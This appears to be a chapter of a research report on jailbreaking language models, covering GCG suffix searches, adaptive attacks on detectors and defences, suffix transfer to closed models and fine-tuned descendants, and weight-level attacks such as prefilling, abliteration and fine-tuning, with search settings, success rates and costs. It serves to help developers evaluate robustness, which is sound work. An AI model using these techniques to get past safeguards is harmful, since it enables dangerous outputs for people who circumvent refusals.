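In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided disputes over what counts as harmful by forbidding a single word, "purple". A defence fails if the model writes the word and succeeds otherwise, so outputs can be scored without error.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", such as which basketball team wears purple. Three models with 7 billion weights each avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers. After the researchers trained the models to prefer answers without it, all three avoided it in every answer to 285 new questions.

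GCG still got the trained models to say "purple". With a universal suffix that aimed to make the reply start with "Purple", they avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues then trained the models on questions with such suffixes attached. This gave 100% protection against new suffixes made for the earlier version of each model. But when they ran the search again on the newly trained models, protection fell to 8.7% for Llama-IT (an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama), 0% for Vicuna and 7.7% for Llama-2-Chat.

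Each search that worked used the following settings:

| Model | No defence | Trained to avoid the word | Also trained against suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-Chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps, hand-made starting string | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, no chat template |

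A suffix took 12 A100-hours on average, and a tester who used GCG's defaults of 20 tokens and 500 steps would probably have found nothing on any of the trained models. For Llama-IT, the successful search took about 17 times as much compute per request as a default run. Vicuna is an exception, as the extra training appears to have made it easier to attack. But the middle column gives averages over many suffixes, while the last gives only the best suffix found, so this difference may not be real.

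The starting string mattered most for Llama-2-Chat. Kim and colleagues looked by hand for prompts that brought the model close to the forbidden word, a step that a fully automatic test would have left out. They found some that made the model write the word in odd capitals, and started the search from these.

Llama-2-Chat is the one model that arguably withstood the attacks. After training against suffixes, it resisted everything Kim and colleagues tried as long as they kept its chat template. Hand-written prompts, GCG and the two combined produced only odd capitalization, even after 3,000 steps with 200 tokens. The attack succeeded once they removed the template during the search. Someone who has the weights can do that easily, but a customer typing into a shop's chat window can't. For the customer, the null result stands, but nobody knows whether the model is robust or the search was still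 too weak.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

In most of these cases, the search failed until someone adapted it to the defence. Kim and colleagues saw the same thing when the defence was an ordinary instruction. They told Llama-2-Chat never to write "purple", and it withstood 86.3% of prompts with suffixes found without that instruction. When they searched again with the instruction in place, it withstood 0.7%.

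JBShield, a more recent case, is a detector that reads a model's activations and blocks prompts that look like jailbreaks. Its designers reported that in some settings no attack got through, including attacks with a modified GCG objective. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that standard GCG also failed against it. They then changed the objective to take the detector into account, and the success rate on Llama-3-8B rose to 46.2% on average and 53.4% in the best setting. These are percentages of the suffixes the search produced. The best setting produced 88 suffixes for 100 requests, so it succeeded on 47 requests. The search had the same limit of 600 iterations throughout, so a higher limit doesn't explain the difference.

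Derya and Sunar also propose a detector. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much compute. This is encouraging, but the same people designed the defence and the attack, as with JBShield's original 0%.

Nasr and colleagues did the same kind of work on a larger scale. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and got above 90% against most of them. One was Meta-SecAlign, which had a rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% on theirs. (The AI-written search programs described earlier also beat it, which is further evidence that older methods understated such weaknesses.)

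Most of these successes didn't come from gradients. Nasr and colleagues, two of whom also worked on GCG, call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their gradient attack did reach 96% against one defence, but the trained prompt-writer reached 98%. In a competition with over 500 participants, humans collectively beat every defence they faced. In the subset of scenarios where humans could be compared with an automated search, humans succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%.

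### Is it worth making the attack more expensive?

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by whether it works at all against an attacker with plenty of compute, and they wouldn't call it secure if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in a day. A developer could argue that no defence is perfect, and that a model which takes 12 GPU-hours to break is better than one which takes a few minutes, but Nasr and colleagues reject this as a standard of security. They accept a defence that rests on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, only if the attack is beyond current technology.

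For a hosted service, that standard seems too strict. The company can notice a long series of strange prompts and close the account, so every extra hour the attacker needs helps the company. With an open-weight model, the company can't see the prompts, and the attacker has unlimited time.

The cost still matters if attackers have to pay it repeatedly. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 12 hours cost $24. If the suffix is universal, one person can pay that once and post the suffix for everyone. If each request needs its own suffix, 1,000 requests would cost $24,000, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. A delay can also help, for example if people move to a newer model before anyone breaks the old one.

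Making suffixes harder to find achieves little against people who have the model's weights and an easier way to remove its refusals. The effort needed to find a suffix also tends to fall as search methods improve, so a developer who measures it with a 2023 program will overestimate what an attacker needs in 2026.

### Getting more out of a null result

The tester can estimate how often the search finds a working suffix when one exists by running it, with the same settings, on a control model known to be breakable. Schwinn and Geisler's improved attack, for instance, also reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers. If the search fails on the control too, the program is almost certainly faulty.

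Success on a very weak control shows little more than that the code runs. A harder control would be a copy of the release candidate trained never to write some harmless word. Kim and colleagues needed less than one GPU-hour for each such training run on a 7-billion-parameter model, and all the models they trained this way could be broken. If a search can't make the copy write the word, its failure on the original shouldn't be taken as evidence that the original is robust.

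The loss curve helps show why the search failed. If the loss is still falling when the search stops, the budget was too small. If the loss is low but the model still refuses, the target was a poor choice. In the Purple Problem, a loss of about 0.5 was typically enough to break a model completely. A loss that levels off at a high value is the hardest to interpret, because R2D2's did so and the model was still easy to break by other means. In that case, the tester can try different targets and starting strings, and replace GCG's shortlist with a random one. If the random shortlist does as well, the gradient isn't contributing anything.

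Raising the search budget in stages is more informative than a single large run. Kim and colleagues found that training on more data made the loss fall more slowly, but that enough extra steps always brought it down. If a tester reports results for 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, and for suffixes of 20, 100 and 300 tokens, readers can see whether the search was getting closer to success. They also need to know the number of requests, because with no successes in 50 independent requests, the search's true success rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to the search that was run.

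Someone has to attack the defence that the model actually has. If a detector is part of the product, the search objective should include it. If attackers will hold the weights, the tester should also search without the chat template. PAIR or TAP, which use no gradients, would have exposed R2D2's weakness. Nasr and colleagues note that a defence's designers are often best placed to find its flaws, and urge them to spend time trying to break it by hand. But the designers also have the most to lose if they succeed, so it makes sense to give details of the defence to people who would be glad to break it.

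## Does a suffix found on one model work on others?

Almost every search described so far ran on the model it was meant to attack. A customer using a shop's chat assistant doesn't have the weights of the model behind it, but he can run the search on a surrogate, a different model whose weights he does have, and paste the resulting suffix into the chat. If the suffix works there too, it has transferred. Search programs can also carry over to new models, as the AI-written ones did, but running them still requires the new model's weights. If suffixes transfer easily, publishing a model's weights also helps attackers against models whose weights they don't have.

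### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues searched for a universal suffix on two sizes of Vicuna at once, using 25 requests, and did this twice with different random seeds. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model built on LLaMA. They then tried the suffixes with 388 new requests on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The success rates, in percent, were:

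| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any success among these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

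A suffix found on small open models got GPT-4 to comply with about a third of the requests. Asking GPT-4 in plain English to begin its answer agreeably raised the rate only to 13.1%, so the suffix did more than convey that instruction. Claude 2 hardly ever complied, but Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in its chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model.

The last row counts a success if any of the four strings worked. As with repeated runs, this inflates the rate, but by less than independent attempts would. If the strings were independent, the three GPT-4 rates in the table would combine to about 65%, but the actual rate for all four strings was 46.9%. PaLM 2's rate is inflated further because eight replies were sampled per string, so each request had up to 32 chances to succeed.

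Searching for longer didn't always improve transfer. In the run with four models, transfer to the closed models rose in the first half, as the loss fell steeply, then declined in the second half, as the loss flattened out. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting. Early swaps probably weaken refusals in ways that work on many models, while later ones exploit peculiarities of the models used in the search. A tester who wants to measure transfer should therefore keep suffixes from throughout the run, as well as the one with the lowest loss.

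### Why later results disagree

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated these searches and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the request alone. They tested the suffixes on the 25 requests used in the search, which should have made success easier. The average gain was still zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The suffixes transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B.

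Unlike MPT and Guanaco, the three models with no gain had all been through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models rated higher. Meade and colleagues found preference-trained models hard to attack even with suffixes optimised directly on them. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, such suffixes raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes also failed to transfer reliably between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. They did transfer to GPT-3.5 again, but transferred little to GPT-4.

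The Llama 2 failures may be due more to a weak search than to a limit on transfer. A suffix that barely works on the model it was made for is unlikely to work on another, and other researchers have found much stronger suffixes for Llama 2. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes a batch of 50 suffixes made on that model. The best worked on 92% of harmful requests to Llama 2, although GCG had optimised it for only one request. The batch also contained suffixes that worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

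Both results make sense if most suffixes don't transfer but a few do. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, while the other paper reports the best of 50. Suppose one suffix in 20 transfers well. Three searches would have a 14% chance of producing at least one that does, and 50 searches would have a 92% chance. An attacker needs only one good suffix, but has to find it by trying them on the target model, and a company running a hosted service may notice the attempts.

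Changing the loss can also improve transfer. The paper with the 50 suffixes adds a term to GCG's loss that targets the model's internal refusal mechanism. This raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to over 56%. The same suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36% of those to GPT-4 and 22% of those to GPT-4o.

All of these closed models are now old. Even *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence against suffixes, used Gemini-2.0-Flash, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Mini as its closed targets for transfer. Meade and colleagues point out that companies can also block known suffixes without telling anyone, and outsiders don't know what filters or standing instructions are used with a closed model. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current closed service would respond, and a developer has to test the service to find out.

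### Why suffixes transfer at all

Zou, Wang and colleagues later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a summary of their work, that suffixes transfer "for reasons not fully understood". Their original paper had suggested that suffixes made on Vicuna might work so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. The researchers proposed testing the idea by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

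Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran this kind of test on open models. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of Qwen's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, and they never sent Gemma a harmful request during the training. GCG suffixes made on the retrained Qwen transferred to Gemma better than those made on the original. The same happened with two other pairs of models.

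This is better evidence than the 2023 comparison, because GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 differed in many ways besides their relation to Vicuna. But all the targets were open models without filters, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a hosted service.

It may seem odd that harmless answers should help an attack on refusals. Angell and colleagues think that imitation makes the two models represent text more similarly, and that jailbreaks exploit flaws in those representations. To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated

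$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbours on both lists}}{\text{neighbours on either list}}$$

Training Qwen on Gemma's answers raised its similarity to Gemma from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59.

Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. This comparison used 33 existing jailbreak strategies on 313 requests, so it is less direct evidence about GCG suffixes than the training experiment.

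Other researchers have looked at what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests. They used the refusal direction described earlier, the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If $d$ is this direction and $h$ is the activation at the end of the user's message, a suffix's push against refusal is

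$$\text{push} = h_{\text{without suffix}} \cdot d - h_{\text{with suffix}} \cdot d$$

Suppose the chess question alone scores 8 along the refusal direction and scores 3 with a suffix attached. The push is 5.

Ball and colleagues tested each suffix on the same model with the other 99 requests. On all four models, a larger push was associated with a higher chance of success. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 and by about 3 on Llama 3.2, with the other measured factors at their averages. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less.

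There is less evidence on transfer between models. Push also predicted which suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B would work on Qwen2.5-3B. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama for the analysis to find significant effects. Ball and colleagues note that Llama 3.2 is the more strongly aligned of the two, so a suffix that overcomes its refusal training may easily overcome weaker training. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a general rule, and Meade and colleagues saw no consistent transfer from the strongly trained models they attacked.

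When Ball and colleagues rewarded push in GCG's loss, the success rate across 20 requests to Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but giving push too much weight lowered the rate to about 1%. Push therefore seems to matter, but maximising it does not reliably produce a strong suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) links universal suffixes to another mechanism, in which the suffix dominates the model's attention just before the model answers.

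These explanations are compatible. If two models represent text in similar ways, a suffix that pushes one away from refusal will probably do the same to the other.

### Trying old suffixes on a new model

Before a release, the easiest transfer test is to try suffixes from earlier models on the new one. This needs no gradients and only one reply for each combination of suffix and request. But if the old suffixes fail, that is very weak evidence that no new ones would work. Microsoft ran such a test on its open-weight model phi-4.

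In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five ordinary datasets each, covering general instructions, mathematics and programming. They then attacked the 40 resulting models with 100 harmful requests. The table compares the average success rates of suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with those of GCG run directly on each fine-tuned model.

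| Fine-tuned versions of | Llama 2 and Vicuna suffixes | GCG run directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40.2% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.8% | 59.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 21.8% | 70.2% |

The old suffixes did nearly as well as a new search on models related to one they came from. But they missed almost all of the weaknesses that a new search found in the versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A developer who tried only old suffixes on such a model would conclude that it was nearly immune.

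Still, old suffixes are worth trying, because they occasionally succeed where a direct search fails. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 with circuit breakers was only 2.5%. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports 96% against the same defence for its improved attack, which did not use the defended model's weights. Searching on a different model can avoid whatever blocks the search on the defended one.

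### Suffixes that survive fine-tuning

Many businesses fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and keep the result private. An attacker who knows which open-weight model a business started from can search for suffixes on that model and try them on the private one.

Tan, Wen and colleagues measured how well this works. They also built a stronger attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), for an attacker who has the parent but can't send messages to the descendant. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the parent on unrelated tasks and checks which adversarial prompts still work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to recognise those prompts from the parent's activations, and runs a new search for suffixes that move the activations in the same direction.

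| Parent | GCG run on the parent | PGP run on the parent | GCG run on the descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.4% | 69.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 9.4% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 75.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.0% | 86.2% | 59.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 39.6% | 85.6% | 70.2% |

Ordinary GCG suffixes made on the parent succeeded on the descendants between a third and a little over half as often as suffixes made on the descendant itself. The rates for attacks from the parent slightly understate their success on the descendants, because they count only prompts that worked on both models.

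PGP did better than GCG run with the descendant's own weights. Part of its advantage comes from its search method, which mutates and selects suffixes without using gradients. But a gradient-based version of PGP still worked on 52% to 65% of requests to the five descendants of Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 46% to 50% for GCG run directly on them. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore gave little protection.

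Some of these successes may not be due to the suffix. Fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken a model's refusals, so a descendant might comply with a request that its parent would refuse. A company that wants to know how much risk it has inherited should also test its model on the same requests without the suffix.

Other common changes to a model made little difference to PGP. These included storing the weights at lower precision and using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Further training on human preferences reduced the success rate by 5 to 13 points but left it above 50% for every parent.

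*Snare* reports an apparent exception, in which suffixes from three parent models had a success rate of zero on LoRA versions trained specifically to resist suffix searches. That rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models refused, because the paper also counts an attack as a failure if the model complies but the suffix contains a traceable pattern planted by the defence. In another of its tests, all 91 attacks that got harmful answers counted as failures for this reason.

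Tan, Wen and colleagues propose a defence for companies that fine-tune. Before training, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the parent's weights without changing its outputs. This reduced PGP's success rate on descendants of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 69.6% to 18.2%. The result is surprising, because a suffix that works on the public parent must work equally well on the rearranged one. Any protection must therefore come from the fine-tuning proceeding differently afterwards, and tests with other training settings would help show whether this happens more generally.

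The developer of the parent model can run much the same test before release by fine-tuning a few copies of the release candidate on ordinary tasks and checking which suffixes found on the original still work. Those suffixes deserve the most attention because they are likely to affect products that the developer will never see and can't update.

### Using the release to attack closed models

If a company publishes one model and keeps a stronger one closed, suffixes found on the first may also work on the second, since the two may share training data or one may have learned from the other's outputs. Angell and colleagues found that an attacker could make a surrogate more similar to its target by training it on the target's harmless answers. This training hardly changed the similarity between models from the same family, which suggests that a published model from the same family may already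 be about as good a surrogate as such training can produce.

Transfer between models in the same family varies widely. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made on the smallest Vicuna nearly always worked on larger ones. The prompt-injection suffixes described earlier carried over from Qwen3-4B to the much larger Qwen3-235B in roughly a quarter of cases, while Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. A developer can't infer the risk from the family name but can easily measure it, because it has both models. It should test the closed model with and without the filters that customers would face, since a suffix that only the filters stop will work if someone gets past them.

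The release may also help attackers target other companies' models. When Tan, Wen and colleagues used PGP on one parent and tried the resulting suffixes on descendants of unrelated parents, many combinations had success rates above 60%. Suffixes from Qwen-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B transferred widely, while those from Llama-2-13B had an average success rate of about 37%. The targets were all small open models, so the rates could be much lower on a large closed model.

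Attackers can already use many public models as surrogates, so the developer needs to know whether the new model is a better one. The developer can run the same search, with the same compute, on the release candidate and a few public models, then try both sets of suffixes on the closed targets. If the release candidate's suffixes succeed no more often, publishing the model adds little to the risk from transferred suffixes.

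Testing a suffix on another company's closed model means sending the model harmful requests through its public service, preferably with permission. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. A developer that finds a transferable suffix before a release can likewise share its results with the affected companies, and can hold back its own model's weights until those companies have fixed their closed models.

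## Why search for a suffix when the weights can simply be changed?

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, often within minutes, and then needs no suffix for any request. To test how much harm a published model could do, a developer can likewise remove the refusals and look at what the model produces. On this view, a GCG search measures the difficulty of a method that no sensible person with the weights would use.

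A weight holder can try every attack and keep the one that works best. If $R$ is the share of forbidden requests that get a real answer, then

$$R_{\text{weight holder}} \ge \max(R_{\text{suffix}},\ R_{\text{prefilling}},\ R_{\text{edited weights}},\ R_{\text{fine-tuning}})$$

Suppose that suffixes get the model that refuses to discuss chess to answer 40% of questions, and that fine-tuning gets it to answer 95%. Someone who holds the weights can then get answers to at least 95%, even if the suffix search finds nothing. The suffix result affects this estimate only when it is the highest of the four methods' rates, which it seldom is in published comparisons.

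### Prefilling

GCG uses all its computation to make the target string probable. Someone with the weights can get the same opening without a search, because the model only continues a text, and whoever runs the software decides what that text contains, including the first words of the model's answer. In the worked example, "A common opening" had a probability of 2%, which no longer matters if the tester writes those words into the reply.

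In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, the highest rate of harmful help they saw was 99.4%. The method worked in every threat domain they tested.

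Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. At two bytes per weight, its weights would fill about 75 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A gradient search needs even more memory, but anyone who can run the model can prefill its answers with almost no extra computation. Prefilling therefore has its greatest advantage over GCG on the largest models.

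A company that hosts a model can refuse prefilled answers, but nobody can enforce that restriction once the weights are published. Kien Do, a developer at the security firm Trend Micro, notes that Anthropic removed the feature from its programming interface as of Claude 4.6, and that requests with a prefilled answer now return an error.

Prefilling can fail, as it usually did against the circuit breakers described earlier. But someone who has the weights and meets such a defence can change the weights instead.

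### Removing the refusal direction

Abliteration, which requires no training, estimates a model's refusal direction and edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent anything along it. Every request afterward scores 0 on that direction, even one that scored 8 before, and most of what the model computes stays the same.

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* adds that the program works automatically and requires little technical expertise.

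This was a demonstration, and the newspaper gave no compliance rate. In the earlier experiment by Cakar and colleagues, which did measure compliance, removing the direction from the activations produced harmful answers to 62% of requests, while GCG produced none.

Most people who want an altered model can download one without running the program themselves. Its creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its open models rigorously before release.

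There are also commercial versions. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Californian startup that, within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, launched a model built on it without many of the usual safeguards.

### Fine-tuning and embedding attacks

Developers train models to refuse, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker collects forbidden requests paired with compliant answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more probable. This takes very few examples, presumably because the model can already produce the answers and only has to stop refusing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 10 examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

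Changing the weights takes very little compute. Training an 8-billion-weight model for two passes over 64 examples of 512 tokens each takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, or 25 seconds on the A100 assumed earlier. A default GCG run on the same model would take about 130 times as much compute and produce a suffix for a single request.

Someone with access to the weights can also leave them unchanged and use an embedding attack, as Schwinn and Geisler did to break the circuit breakers defense.

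### The same models, attacked both ways

Che and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack directly. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight methods of "unlearning", training that suppresses a model's knowledge of one subject while trying to keep the rest. The subject was biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each method and added a version already published by one method's designers, for a total of 65.

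The suppressed knowledge was measured with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. The more an attack raises the model's accuracy, the more successful it is.

Five of the 11 attacks changed only the input. These were GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, a hand-written prompt, and BEAST, which builds a string using the model's output probabilities instead of gradients. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the weights or the activations:

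- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the activations at a later layer
- deleting the 15% of weights that seem to matter least
- fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning only a small set of added weights (LoRA) on biology papers

Every attack had to be universal, because a prompt optimised for one multiple-choice question might just make the model print the right letter, which would reveal nothing about the knowledge stored in its weights.

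The table gives accuracy for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods. The last column is the MT-Bench score for conversation, out of 10.

| Model | No attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
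| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, and RMU scrambles its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breakers look nearly perfect to an evaluator who only tries prompts. The best of five prompt attacks recovered two percentage points, while tampering recovered 40. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, held up much better, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

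On six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights, using 64 texts, raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The texts came from a collection of non-hazardous biology papers, so the update can hardly have taught the model the answers, and the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

In a second experiment, Che and colleagues ran the attacks on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. The better of the two direct kinds of fine-tuning, full and LoRA, beat the best of the five input-space attacks on all eight refusing models. It lost on the ninth, which had no refusals to remove.

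### Passes and compute

In these experiments, GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes. An embedding attack took 600 of each. Fine-tuning took 1 to 16 of each, although the paper's appendix also lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples.

Che and colleagues warn that the number of passes doesn't correspond consistently to FLOP, because the attacks used strings of different lengths. A fine-tuning step processes a whole batch of long texts, while checking a GCG candidate may involve only one short prompt. If each GCG pass covers 100 tokens, the shortest GCG run takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. That is less than three times the compute of the 16-step fine-tuning run calculated above, although the GCG run uses 320 times as many passes. The longest GCG run would take about 13 times the compute of fine-tuning.

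These searches were also short. With 512 candidates per iteration, 25,600 forward passes allow only 50 iterations, a tenth of GCG's default. Kim and colleagues needed up to 2,300 iterations to break some of their models. Fine-tuning would probably still have beaten a longer search, because the prompts recovered so little from some models, but the margin might have been smaller.

### A cautious estimate of the worst case

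There may be a prompt that works better than any known one, so evaluators would like an upper estimate of performance that unknown prompts are unlikely to exceed.

Fine-tuning seems to provide a safety margin. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two direct fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input-space attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own attack, which most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the expected load.

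Suppose the chess model answers 5% of questions under the best known suffix and 90% after fine-tuning. Suffixes found next year might raise the 5% to 20% or 60%, but on this evidence they probably won't raise it above 90%. A developer who plans for 90% is therefore being cautious, even about attackers who can't change the weights.

This pattern has been observed but not proven. The original model in the table is a counterexample, since prompts raised its accuracy to 75% and tampering only to 71%. Fine-tuning has an advantage when a model has protections to undo. In the refusal experiment, fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning's success rate was therefore an upper bound for the easily obtained attacks, but not for one of the strongest. A longer fine-tuning run might have restored the bound.

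All 65 models also came from one base model with 8 billion weights. They are far from independent, because most are stages of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues also used tampering results to predict scores on a separate biology test from the UK institute, but most of the relationships were weak after they allowed for each model's general level of biology knowledge.

Across the 65 models, the success of one input-space attack correlated strongly with the success of another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations with tampering attacks were generally weaker. Testers who want to predict how a model will do against a typical prompt attack therefore have a reason to keep running suffix searches instead of replacing them entirely with tampering. Tampering results improved only the predictions of the worst case, raising the fit from 0.77 to 0.83 when the predictor used four attacks.

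The milder tampering attacks, such as perturbing embeddings, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text, tended to do well on the same models as the prompts did, so they help to rank models. Direct fine-tuning works on nearly every model, so it gives a good upper bound on what an attack can achieve but is a poor way to rank models.

### Other models and stronger fine-tuning

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, most with 8 billion weights or fewer. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the other perturbs embeddings. The tuning program Optuna tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack.

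They scored replies with StrongREJECT, a grader that runs from 0 (harmless) to 1. They also discarded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without that rule, the results can mislead, because a model may comply with any request but be too damaged to give a useful answer. Full fine-tuning with settings chosen only for harmfulness cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

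Even with the rule, the best attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning averaged 0.81 and full fine-tuning 0.82. The strongest attack, which averaged 0.84, was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt.

Larger models were no safer. With LoRA and only 64 examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

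Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, such as circuit breakers. The defences mostly made no difference. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR was only about 18% accurate on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps. Once tuned for this setting, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and controls the process, but someone who holds the weights has no reason to accept those limits on data and training steps.

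Hossain and colleagues found the embedding attack comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which seems to conflict with Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate. Much of the difference may come from scoring. Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack as successful if any of up to 20 replies complied, while StrongREJECT also measures how specific and convincing a reply is.

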